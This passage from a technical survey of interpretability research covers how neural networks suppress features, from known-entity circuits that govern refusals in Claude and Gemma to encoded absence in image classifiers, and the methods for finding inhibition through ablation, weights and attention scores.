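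Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited these known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model refused.

The false citation therefore seems to have two causes. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer. The model then named a plausible paper based on the information it did have, such as his connection with deep learning.

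This single example, in which a strong intervention restored the refusal, doesn't show how often false answers arise in this way. Other false answers may have nothing to do with familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about describing the circuit as the model's knowledge of what it knows. The features may only estimate, from how familiar a name is, whether the model probably has an answer. That estimate would be right for Jordan's sport but wrong for Karpathy's papers. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models have more sophisticated versions of the circuit.

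### Entity recognition in Gemma and Llama

Some months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported related features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The study used many names instead of a few matched prompts, and sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess facts about an entity it does not know, or fail on the few facts tested about an entity it does know.

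For each feature, they measured how often it fired on the last token of known and of unknown names and took the difference:

score for unknown entities = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

They calculated this separately for each of the four types and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that scored 0.8 for players but only 0.1 for songs would rank low. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top feature for unknown entities fires on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", while its known-entity counterpart fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity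 features less often.

These scores depend on when a feature is silent as well as when it fires, because an ideal feature for unknown entities fires on every unknown name and no known ones. But they don't show whether a known name suppresses the feature or fails to activate it. The attribution graphs for Claude provide evidence on this because they contain negative edges from the known-entity features.

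To test whether the features influence refusal, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a multiple of a feature's output direction d to the residual stream:

x_new = x + α · d

Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the rate only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. A comparison experiment used ten randomly chosen features at the same strength.

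The value of α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream at those layers, so this experiment also went far beyond normal activity. Another of their tests avoids this problem by removing the unknown-entity direction from everything the model writes:

W_new = W − W · dᵀ · d

Here d is a row vector of length 1, and W is any matrix that writes to the residual stream. Removing the direction made the model refuse much less often. This is better evidence that the direction contributes to refusals in normal use, although removing it also affects anything else the model uses it for.

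Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma refuse a question about a famous basketball player, but activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude refuse. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and different ways of intervening. Lindsey and colleagues regard their own results as corroborating the earlier study. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their experiments on the larger Gemma model and on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found similar but weaker effects on refusal.

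The Gemma results also suggest how the circuit develops. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with sparse autoencoders trained only on the base model, before its training as an assistant, yet the directions changed refusals in the chat model. The base model thus already seems to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training may connect this distinction to refusal. That would fit Claude, where general assistant features activate the "can't answer" features.

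In Gemma, entity recognition also affects how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads in the upper layers, such as L18H5 and L20H3 in the smaller model, move facts about an entity from its name to the position where the model predicts the answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction at a known name, the heads attended less to the name. Adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to refuse and also reduce its retrieval of facts. Anthropic's graphs could not show such an effect in Claude because they hold attention patterns fixed.

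Neither kind of feature directly measures whether the model knows the particular fact it is asked for. Such a measure would have helped in the Karpathy case. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. They used only questions that the model had answered and read its features just before the answer began. The feature that best separated right answers from wrong ones fires in other texts on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, its activation distinguished them correctly about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

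## Image classifiers that use the absence of a concept

Image classifiers have units that are more active when a picture lacks a particular part, such as the snout of a certain breed of dog. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similarly more active when a question contains no familiar name. Researchers were reading inhibition from the weights of an image classifier in 2020, years before anyone traced refusals in Claude.

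### Inhibition between detectors in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into classes, including about a hundred kinds of dog. A convolutional network applies the same unit at every position in the image, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel. The weights from one channel to another form a small grid, with one entry for each relative position. When the earlier unit fires at one of these positions, it excites the later unit if the entry is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative.

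Some units in an early layer detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. They receive input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a simple detector with the same orientation form a curve of positive values in the 5 × 5 grid, surrounded by small negative or zero values. The weights from one with the opposing orientation are negative along the curve. The later unit therefore adds evidence for its own curve and subtracts evidence for the opposite one.

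A larger circuit recognises dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and later units respond to either of them. If L and R are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, a one-step version with weights of 1 and −1 is

left = ReLU(L − R),  right = ReLU(R − L),  head = left + right

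| Picture | L | R | left | right | head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal evidence for both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, inhibition removes the weak evidence for the wrong direction, and "right" becomes a suppressed unit. In the last row, the two kinds of evidence cancel, so the circuit responds to either direction but not to both, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. It also has more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so a real head detector does not have to fall to zero. They read the circuit from the weights and had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

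Activations alone show much less about inhibition than the weights do. *Curve Detectors* reports that one curve-detecting unit fires in just 11% of cases and has an average pre-activation of about −200. It recommends looking at the values before the ReLU, which show how close the unit was to firing. But a negative value could come from the unit's bias, so an analyst needs the weights to tell whether another unit was responsible.

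According to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative, so the amount of inhibition in InceptionV1 is not unusual. An explanation of a rabbit detector that includes only the leg, ear and eye detectors that excite it is therefore incomplete.

### A causal definition

Hesse and colleagues define encoded absence by the effect of adding a concept, so their definition also applies to networks that are too large to study weight by weight. In symbols, a neuron j encodes the absence of a concept in a picture x if

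f_j(x with the concept) < f_j(x without the concept)

where f_j is the neuron's activation. The comparison is between two versions of the same picture. It would not be enough to find that a neuron is usually low on pictures that contain the concept. A bedroom detector is low on pictures of cows because few cows stand in bedrooms, but adding a cow to a bedroom might not change its activation at all.

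A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs positive input as well as a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept. Hesse and colleagues describe three possible sources of this positive input. A bias keeps the neuron on by default, whatever else is in the picture. An average over the previous layer gives it a positive input that varies with the picture as a whole. If the input comes from a unit for another concept, the neuron fires when that concept is present and the inhibiting one is absent (A ∧ ¬B). As an example of this third type, they cite some visual neurons in fruit flies, which respond to rightward motion unless there is also leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions, so these neurons help the fly distinguish it from something that is only moving right.

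### Why the missing concept does not appear in an explanation

Researchers often explain image classifiers with heatmaps made by attribution methods such as integrated gradients, which divide a class score among the pixels. Another common tool is *feature visualisation*, a search for the images or patches that activate a unit most strongly.

Heatmaps and searches for the most activating image, in their usual form, cannot show a concept whose absence matters. If a classifier recognises an Irish setter partly because there is no spaniel's snout, a heatmap of the setter has no snout to highlight. A search for the most activating image will also tend to produce an image without the snout, because the snout would lower the activation.

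Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image had 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels on a black background, and half of the images had one green pixel as well. After training, one unit in the first layer responded to green and the other responded to red and blue. The "no green" output had a positive weight from the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight from the green unit. With simplified weights, and sums instead of the averages that the network used, the two outputs are

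no green = 0.2n − 3g

green = 3g − 0.2n

where n is the number of red, blue or mixed pixels and g is the number of green ones. With ten such pixels and no green one, "no green" is 2 and "green" is −2. Adding a green pixel changes them to −1 and 1, so the network gives the other answer.

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the "no green" output:

| Tool | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of an image without a green pixel | +0.2 on each of the ten other pixels |
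| Most activating patch | red and blue pixels |
| Heatmap of an image with a green pixel | +0.2 on each of the ten other pixels, −3 on the green one |
| Least activating patch | a green pixel |

The first two rows suggest that the output detects red and blue. The last two are the remedies that Hesse and colleagues propose. *Non-target attribution* computes the heatmap for one class on images from other classes. If the class depends on the absence of a concept, the concept will appear in some of those images and receive a negative attribution. *Visualisation by minimisation* searches for the input that gives a unit its lowest value. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU would give every inhibiting input the same value, 0.

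Hesse and colleagues' contribution was to interpret the results of existing calculations as evidence about missing concepts. Some adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a classifier err, had already used gradients for a class other than the correct one, and earlier work on visualisation had minimised activations.

An existing method, which swaps patches between two images until the predicted class changes, correctly picked out the green pixel but could not show which output was responsible. In the simplified network, the green pixel raises one output by 3 and lowers the other by 3, and either change could reverse the prediction.

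The definition is broad enough that a neuron can encode an absence that is useless for the task. In the trained network, the "green" output had a negative weight from the red-and-blue unit, like the −0.2n above, so by this definition the output encodes the absence of red and blue pixels. But the number of red and blue pixels doesn't help in finding a green one.

### Inserting patches into photographs

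Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three full-sized classifiers trained on ImageNet. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that treats pieces of an image as tokens. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image and recorded the new activation. Some patches were random, and others came from a search for the parts of ImageNet photographs that gave the channel or neuron its highest or lowest activation.

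| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch also hides part of the image and creates unnatural edges, so the least activating patches are best compared with random ones. The difference is large in the two convolutional networks and small in ViT-B/16. Compared with random patches, the least activating ones significantly changed all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts measure how widespread the effect is, not how strong it is in a typical channel. Within ResNet-50, the effect was strongest in the first and last of its four blocks. In the third, the least activating patches lowered the average only from 0.24 to 0.18.

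The figures for the convolutional networks are averages over all positions in the image, including those under the patch. With larger patches of 64 × 64 pixels, both averages fell below zero, so the values must have been taken before a ReLU. A patch can therefore lower the average by producing strongly negative values at its own position, even if the unit's response to the rest of the image doesn't change. A ReLU would remove part of that effect. The measure for ViT-B/16 is even more local because it uses only the lowest value among all tokens. Hesse and colleagues chose it after finding that the token summarising the whole image hardly reacted to the patches.

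A stronger test is whether the patches change the network's answer. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the image's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal may also provide evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches to lower activations but not raise them, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So suppression alone changes some answers, but most of the 84% probably comes from activations that the patches raise. Hesse and colleagues consider the 8.2% figure conservative because they chose patches for only one channel per image.

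Hesse and colleagues noticed that many individual channels in ResNet-50 combine the presence of one class with the absence of a similar one. For example, a channel that matters for recognising Border Collies had its lowest activations on patches with features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would be a sensible way to separate classes that share most of their parts. However, the examples make the channels look tidier than they are, because they picked three of the eight lowest patches by hand for each channel. In two channels for which they show all eight, the patches contain several different concepts.

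### A bias that depends on a missing patch

A classifier that encodes the absence of a concept can also make errors that the usual corrections miss. In a public collection of photographs of skin lesions, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches, so a classifier may learn that a patch means "benign". Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias in a training set of 1,168 images by adding an artificial patch to every benign image and to none of the malignant ones.

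The network trained on these images was 99% accurate on test images with the same bias. On test images without patches, it recognised 99% of malignant lesions but only 4% of benign ones. It had apparently learned to call a lesion malignant if there was no patch.

The usual correction penalizes the network during training whenever pixels in the patch receive attribution for the correct class. Only the benign images contained patches, so the penalty applied only to the "benign" score, and a patch could still lower the "malignant" score. Suppose a malignant lesion scores 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", and a patch subtracts 3 from the "malignant" score without changing the "benign" score. The network classifies the lesion correctly without the patch, but with the patch the scores are −1 and 0, so the network classifies it as benign.

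Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised the patch's attribution for both scores:

loss = classification error + λ · (|patch's effect on "benign"| + |patch's effect on "malignant"|)

The second term uses non-target attribution because it concerns the "malignant" score on benign images. The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Correction | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
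|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| For the patch's presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| For presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A network trained without the bias also reached 0.81 on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their correction removed the bias. The last column does not fully support this, because even with both corrections the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. They don't report how patches affect the network trained without the bias, so some of this drop may occur just because the patch is an unfamiliar object.

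The gain from 0.77 to 0.81 is also small, and λ was chosen by its results on unbiased data. When only half of the training samples contained the bias, both corrections gave 0.83 on images without patches, and the uncorrected network reached 0.82. The benefit of including absence was clearer on malignant images with patches, where accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.64. The extra correction also helped a vision transformer, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

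### Pertinent negatives

An earlier method looks for missing evidence in the input instead of inside the network. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the term *pertinent negative* from medicine, where it means a factor whose absence is necessary for a conclusion. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, flu is more likely, so sputum and chills are pertinent negatives for flu.

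For a classifier, the method searches for the smallest addition δ to an input x that would change the answer. A handwritten 3, for example, becomes a 5 if someone adds a short horizontal line at the top. The network's answer of "3" therefore depends on the absence of that line. The search minimises

c · margin + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖²

The margin is the score of the original answer minus the highest other score, and it cannot fall below a fixed limit. The next two terms keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical images, so the last term is large if the altered image looks unrealistic.

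Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, whose absence from an image supports the answer, from pixels with negative attribution, which are present and count against the answer. Non-target attribution connects the two ideas by finding something that counts against a class in one image and treating its absence from another image as support for that class.

A pertinent negative need not be an encoded absence. Suppose an image of a digit scores 6 for "3" and 4 for "5", and adding a line raises the "5" score to 7 without changing the "3" score. The line changes the answer to "5", so it is a pertinent negative for "3". But it does not lower the "3" score, so the "3" output does not encode the line's absence.

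The method also needs a pixel value that means "nothing here", such as black for white digits on a black background. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value. But Hesse and colleagues point out that a black pixel in a photograph can be part of a black object. Changing it might remove one concept while adding another. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested pertinent negatives on digits, records of company purchases and brain scans, but not on photographs.

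### Labels that contain NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons with logical formulas. One neuron in a scene-recognition network was labelled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which sounds as if the neuron encodes the absence of blue.

The method starts from photographs in which people have marked the concepts pixel by pixel. It marks the positions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the region that a formula describes:

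overlap = (positions in both) / (positions in at least one)

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes what a neuron detects with formulas that join concepts using AND, OR and NOT. It builds longer formulas from shorter ones, keeping the ten best at each step. Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average overlap between a neuron's activations and its formula from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of those combinations had the form "A AND NOT B".

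But NOT can improve the overlap even if the excluded concept has no effect on the neuron. Suppose water covers 1,000 positions, of which 600 are blue, and a neuron fires on 300 of the other 400. The overlap with "water" is 300/1,000 = 0.30, and with "water AND NOT blue" it is 300/400 = 0.75. The neuron might respond to white foam and be unaffected by blue. Because the method treats all activations below the threshold alike, it can't distinguish a neuron that blue inhibits from one that blue doesn't excite.

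Hesse and colleagues tested these labels by inserting patches that contained the concept after NOT. In the VGG19 channels with such a label, random patches gave an average of 2.53 and patches with the excluded concept gave 2.51. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. The excluded concepts therefore had no inhibiting effect on average, although a few labels could still have been right about inhibition. The labels may still correctly describe where a neuron fires, which is all the overlap measures.

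Later work has tried to improve the formulas. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) fits separate formulas to several ranges of activation, because the original labels describe only the highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that keeping only a few formulas at each step may miss the best one. Both methods still measure overlap, so neither would show that adding the excluded concept lowers the activation.

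### Cost, unnatural images and other kinds of units

Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation in the skin-lesion experiment, which had only two classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so computing a heatmap for every class on every image is impractical. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least activating patches first and computing heatmaps only for the photographs that contain them. In ResNet-50, the average negative attribution on these photographs was 178, compared with 112 on random ones. Because the value was high even for random photographs, negative attribution alone is weak evidence of an encoded absence.

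Pasting a patch into an image only approximates adding a concept to the scene. Hesse and colleagues could check this approximation in the two experiments where they controlled how the images were made. In the green-pixel experiment, adding the pixel properly and pasting a patch both lowered the "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11. For skin lesions, the "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added the colourful patch as in the training data, and to −0.98 when they pasted in a patch from another image, so pasting exaggerated the effect. Comparable checks on ordinary photographs would need a way to add a snout to a scene without changing anything else.

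The experiments also treat single neurons or channels as the units that encode concepts, which can miss concepts that a network represents across several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron seemed to cover. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition to arbitrary directions in a layer's activations but did not test this version.

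Minimisation is also ambiguous for units whose negative values carry information. With an activation function that is roughly symmetric around zero, such as tanh, a network could represent a concept's presence with a negative value and its absence with a positive one. The input with the lowest activation would then show the concept that the unit detects. Gated neurons in language models raise a similar problem because their activations can also be strongly negative. Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts inhibit a language model's next-token predictions, but they tested only image classifiers.

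## Searching for suppressors without knowing where to look

A contrastive pair of prompts reveals a suppressed feature only if the analyst correctly guesses how the prompts should differ, such as in whether a name is familiar. Without such a guess, the analyst has to search the silent features, or their possible suppressors, automatically.

### Features "one ablation away" from firing

Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features and listing the silent features that then fire. They describe the silent features as only "one ablation away" from being active. They offer this as possible future work and had not tested it.

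The procedure works on the three-unit network. For a known name, removing k raises r from 0 to 1, so r goes on the list, and the same run identifies k as its suppressor. The amount of computation also seems manageable for a short prompt. With 235 active features at each of 20 tokens, there are 4,700 features to remove, and each run shows the effect on every silent feature at once.

However, the list would include some features that hardly affect the output. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.98, removing almost anything that slightly lowers its pre-activation will make it fire. The analyst therefore needs to run a second test, setting the listed feature to its new value in an otherwise normal run and checking whether the output changes. Setting r to 1 lowers a from 1 to 0, so r passes.

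### Two suppressors at once

The procedure fails when a feature has more suppressors than it needs, as in the earlier example r = ReLU(1 − 2k₁ − 2k₂) with both suppressors at 1:

| Removed | Input to r | r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 |
| k₁ | −1 | 0 |
| k₂ | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

No single removal makes r fire, so r never gets on the list. The procedure is more likely to miss features that are more thoroughly suppressed.

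This could easily happen in a language model. In the made-up Michael Jordan example, a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1 received +5 from assistant features and −8 from known-entity and known-answer features. Suppose the −8 comes from four features that contribute −2 each. Removing one leaves a pre-activation of −1 and removing two leaves 1, which is still not above the threshold, so the analyst would have to remove three to make the feature fire.

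*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this problem to an old one in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one cause at a time leads to the conclusion that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

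Mueller counts the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as a case of preemption. Screening by ablating one component at a time works well for such cases, because removing the active cause makes the backup take effect, but it fails for overdetermination.

It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them makes a measurable difference. With silent features, that difference can be missed even when the causes add up. Removing one of k₁ and k₂, whose contributions are additive, raises the input to r from −3 to −1, but the ReLU turns both values into 0, so anyone who records only r sees no difference.

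Testing every pair of the 4,700 features would take about 11 million runs. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which finds the best single removal, keeps it, and then finds the best second removal. For r, this fails at the first step if the search ranks removals by their effect on r's activation, since either first removal leaves it at 0. Ranking them by their effect on r's pre-activation works, because the pre-activation rises from −3 to −1 with the first removal and to 1 with the second.

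The pre-activation makes most of the search unnecessary. With attention and normalisation frozen, it is a sum of contributions, so the analyst can sort the negative ones by size and count how many must be removed before the total passes the threshold. By this count, ablating two of them would make r fire. However, the calculation covers only direct contributions and must be repeated for each silent feature.

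Mueller also recommends both ablating active components and injecting activity into inactive ones. Injection finds r straight away, however many suppressors it has, because setting r to 1 turns a off. But it doesn't show what was suppressing r, and it also picks out every other inactive feature that would have changed the answer if it had fired, so both interventions are needed.

### An ablation screen with 52,116 effects

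Kendiukhov's study of single-cell models is close to a large-scale one-ablation screen, because it tracked later features without selecting them in advance. As explained earlier, the effects it labels inhibitory fit excitation better than inhibition.

The study's own examples confirm this. It lists the link from a DNA-repair feature to a DNA-damage feature as inhibitory, with an effect of −1.87 standard deviations, but the text says that the first feature drives the second. The share of effects in which the target rose, which are the candidates for inhibition, varied considerably over the four experiments:

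| Model and cells | Significant effects | Target rose |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, one cell line | 52,116 | 19.9% |
| Geneformer, same cells, features trained on several tissues | 8,298 | 20.1% |
| Geneformer, cells from several tissues, same features | 5,098 | 10.6% |
| scGPT, cells from several tissues | 31,380 | 34.5% |

The first row alone contains about 10,400 candidates. Kendiukhov also interprets the rises as releases from suppression, and thinks the higher share in scGPT, a second model of gene activity, means that scGPT's features compete more.

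A rise in a target when a source feature is removed does not establish that the source suppressed it directly. The source may have excited another feature that did. Removing a feature can also change the normalisation factor and so raise other features slightly, with no suppressor involved. The counts combine targets that started from zero with targets that were already active and became more so, although only the first kind were suppressed units. They also miss any target with redundant suppressors.

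The screen also depended on prior choices. Kendiukhov selected 120 of the 82,944 features in the dictionaries, 30 at each of four layers, because they had clear biological labels. Removing each of these in turn took 7.5 hours. At that rate, doing the same for every feature would take about seven months, and it would still not test the removal of several features at once.

### Signed contributions to a silent feature

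Another approach starts from the silent feature and works backwards. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do this for FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates an image by starting with noise and removing it over several steps. They trained transcoders for 16 of the model's layers, with separate ones for text and image. As in the attribution graphs for Claude, they froze attention and normalisation, so the pre-activation h of a chosen feature is a sum of contributions from earlier sources, plus a constant b.

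Mazur and colleagues explain h instead of the activation partly because h remains informative when the feature is off. It can, for example, help to separate a suppressed feature from an idle one. In the following made-up case, the two have the same activation and even the same pre-activation:

| | b | Positive contributions | Negative contributions | h | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed feature | 1 | +4 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
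| Idle feature | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Real features are less clear-cut, since most of them receive many small contributions of both signs.

The method keeps a source if the absolute size of its contribution exceeds a threshold, so it keeps strong suppressors. A later step can hide them, because Mazur and colleagues make the graph readable by adding up each feature's contributions over all positions, and the image alone has 1,024. A feature that contributes −3 at one position and +3 at another then appears to contribute nothing, and they warn about such cancellations. The method also includes only active features as sources, as in the graphs for Claude.

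Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, and takes about 40 minutes on a fast graphics processor. A person still has to choose the feature. Mazur and colleagues found their candidates by browsing the dictionary or comparing prompts, and looked at roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs. A signed graph can therefore show what is suppressing a given feature, but not which silent features are worth examining.

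Their interventions suggest that the graphs are useful once a target is found. One experiment was meant to correct the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tend to fire together with the target. Firing together is an even worse guide for finding suppressors.

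### Weights that are the same for every prompt

If a suppressor always acts on the same feature, its influence should be visible in the weights, without any prompt. For two transcoder features i and j, the direct weight is

V = (output vector of i) · (input vector of j)

A negative V means that i, when active, lowers j's pre-activation. In InceptionV1, researchers could read inhibition between curve detectors from weights like these.

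Searching for suppressors is difficult in a language model because millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call the accidental weights interference. Two features that never fire in the same text can have a large weight between them that has no effect on what the model does. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games in a smaller, 18-layer model, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

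To remove the interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features fire together:

adjusted weight = V · (average of aᵢ · aⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and the target, averaged over a large sample of text. For the games feature, adjusting the weights brought many more sensible connections to the top. But if i prevents j from firing, aᵢ · aⱼ is always 0, and so is the adjusted weight.

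The next table shows the effect for a source that fires at strength 4 on 100 of 1,000 questions:

| Relation between source and target | V | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Source excites target, which fires at 8 on the same 100 questions | +2 | 8 |
| Source suppresses target, which fires at 8 on the other 900 | −2 | 0 |
| The same, but target still fires at 1 on 10 of the source's 100 | −2 | −0.01 |
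| Interference between features that never fire together | −2 | 0 |

Complete suppression and interference both come out as 0, so the filter removes the suppressor together with the noise. Incomplete suppression passes the filter but ends up far below an excitatory connection with a weight of the same size. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem and regard it as the weight-level counterpart of the silent features missing from their graphs.

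In a study of addition, researchers kept only features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, then looked at all the weights between them. Because this filter applies to each feature separately, two features that never fire together can both pass. The analyst has to choose a kind of prompt, but this requires a less specific guess than choosing a contrastive pair does.

Within such a domain, the absence of joint firing can be a clue to suppression. The two features in the second row of the table would fire together on about 90 of the 1,000 questions if they were independent, but they never do. Across all text, an absence of joint firing is usually uninformative. Two features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens would hardly ever coincide in a sample of 10 million, whether or not one suppressed the other. If two features are both common in a domain but rarely fire together, a negative weight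 between them would be a reasonable candidate for an ablation test.

These weights still leave out everything that passes through attention. In the question about Michael Jordan, the name comes before the position where the answer begins, so its influence can only reach that position through attention heads.

### Signed attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to show why a head attends where it does. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

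score = Σ qᵢ · kⱼ · wᵢⱼ + (terms for biases and reconstruction errors)

In this formula, qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it may attend to, and wᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. A negative term lowers the score. No ReLU cuts the score off at zero, so negative terms remain visible even when the head attends elsewhere.

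The clearest example concerns true and false statements. Asked to answer yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" instead of "yellow" it answers "No". In both cases, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer back to largely generic features on the word "banana", which did not explain the difference. What differed was the set of heads that carried the information. They call one set concordance heads and the other discordance heads:

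| Pair of features | Score of concordance heads | Score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | raised | lowered |
| Red and banana | lowered | raised |

A match between the colour and the fruit therefore makes the concordance heads attend to "banana" and keeps the discordance heads from doing so, and a mismatch does the opposite. The concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads activate one for discordant statements, which leads to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right colour first and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

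They tested the account on the "yellow" prompt by weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one, only in the input from which these heads calculate their scores. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and interventions of moderate strength changed the answer to "No". In further tests, scaling a single head's output was enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. One possible reason is that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

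The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", features for numbers that are five apart interacted with the "5", raising the score of the concordance heads and lowering that of the discordance heads. When the prompt had "6" instead of "5", both effects reversed.

This shows more than the earlier graphs could, but it does not yet automate the search for inhibition. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. The softmax also makes positions compete for attention. If "banana" has a score of 1 and another word has a score of 3, "banana" gets only 12% of the attention between the two, even if no negative term contributed to its score. To explain why a head did not attend to a word, the analyst may have to look at the scores of all the other words. Kamath and colleagues report that they have no way to pick out the important inhibitory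 effects except by manual inspection.

Kamath and colleagues observed that interactions between features are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, and that the weights alone show the same tendency. An analyst could therefore rank heads by this tendency in the weights before choosing any prompt, which might help to narrow the search. Kamath and colleagues used the observation only to support what they had already found.

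Their experiments also ran into redundancy. To stop the model from copying "Sally" in the text about Aunt Sally, they had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, which is preemption in Mueller's sense.

### How far a second prompt narrows the search

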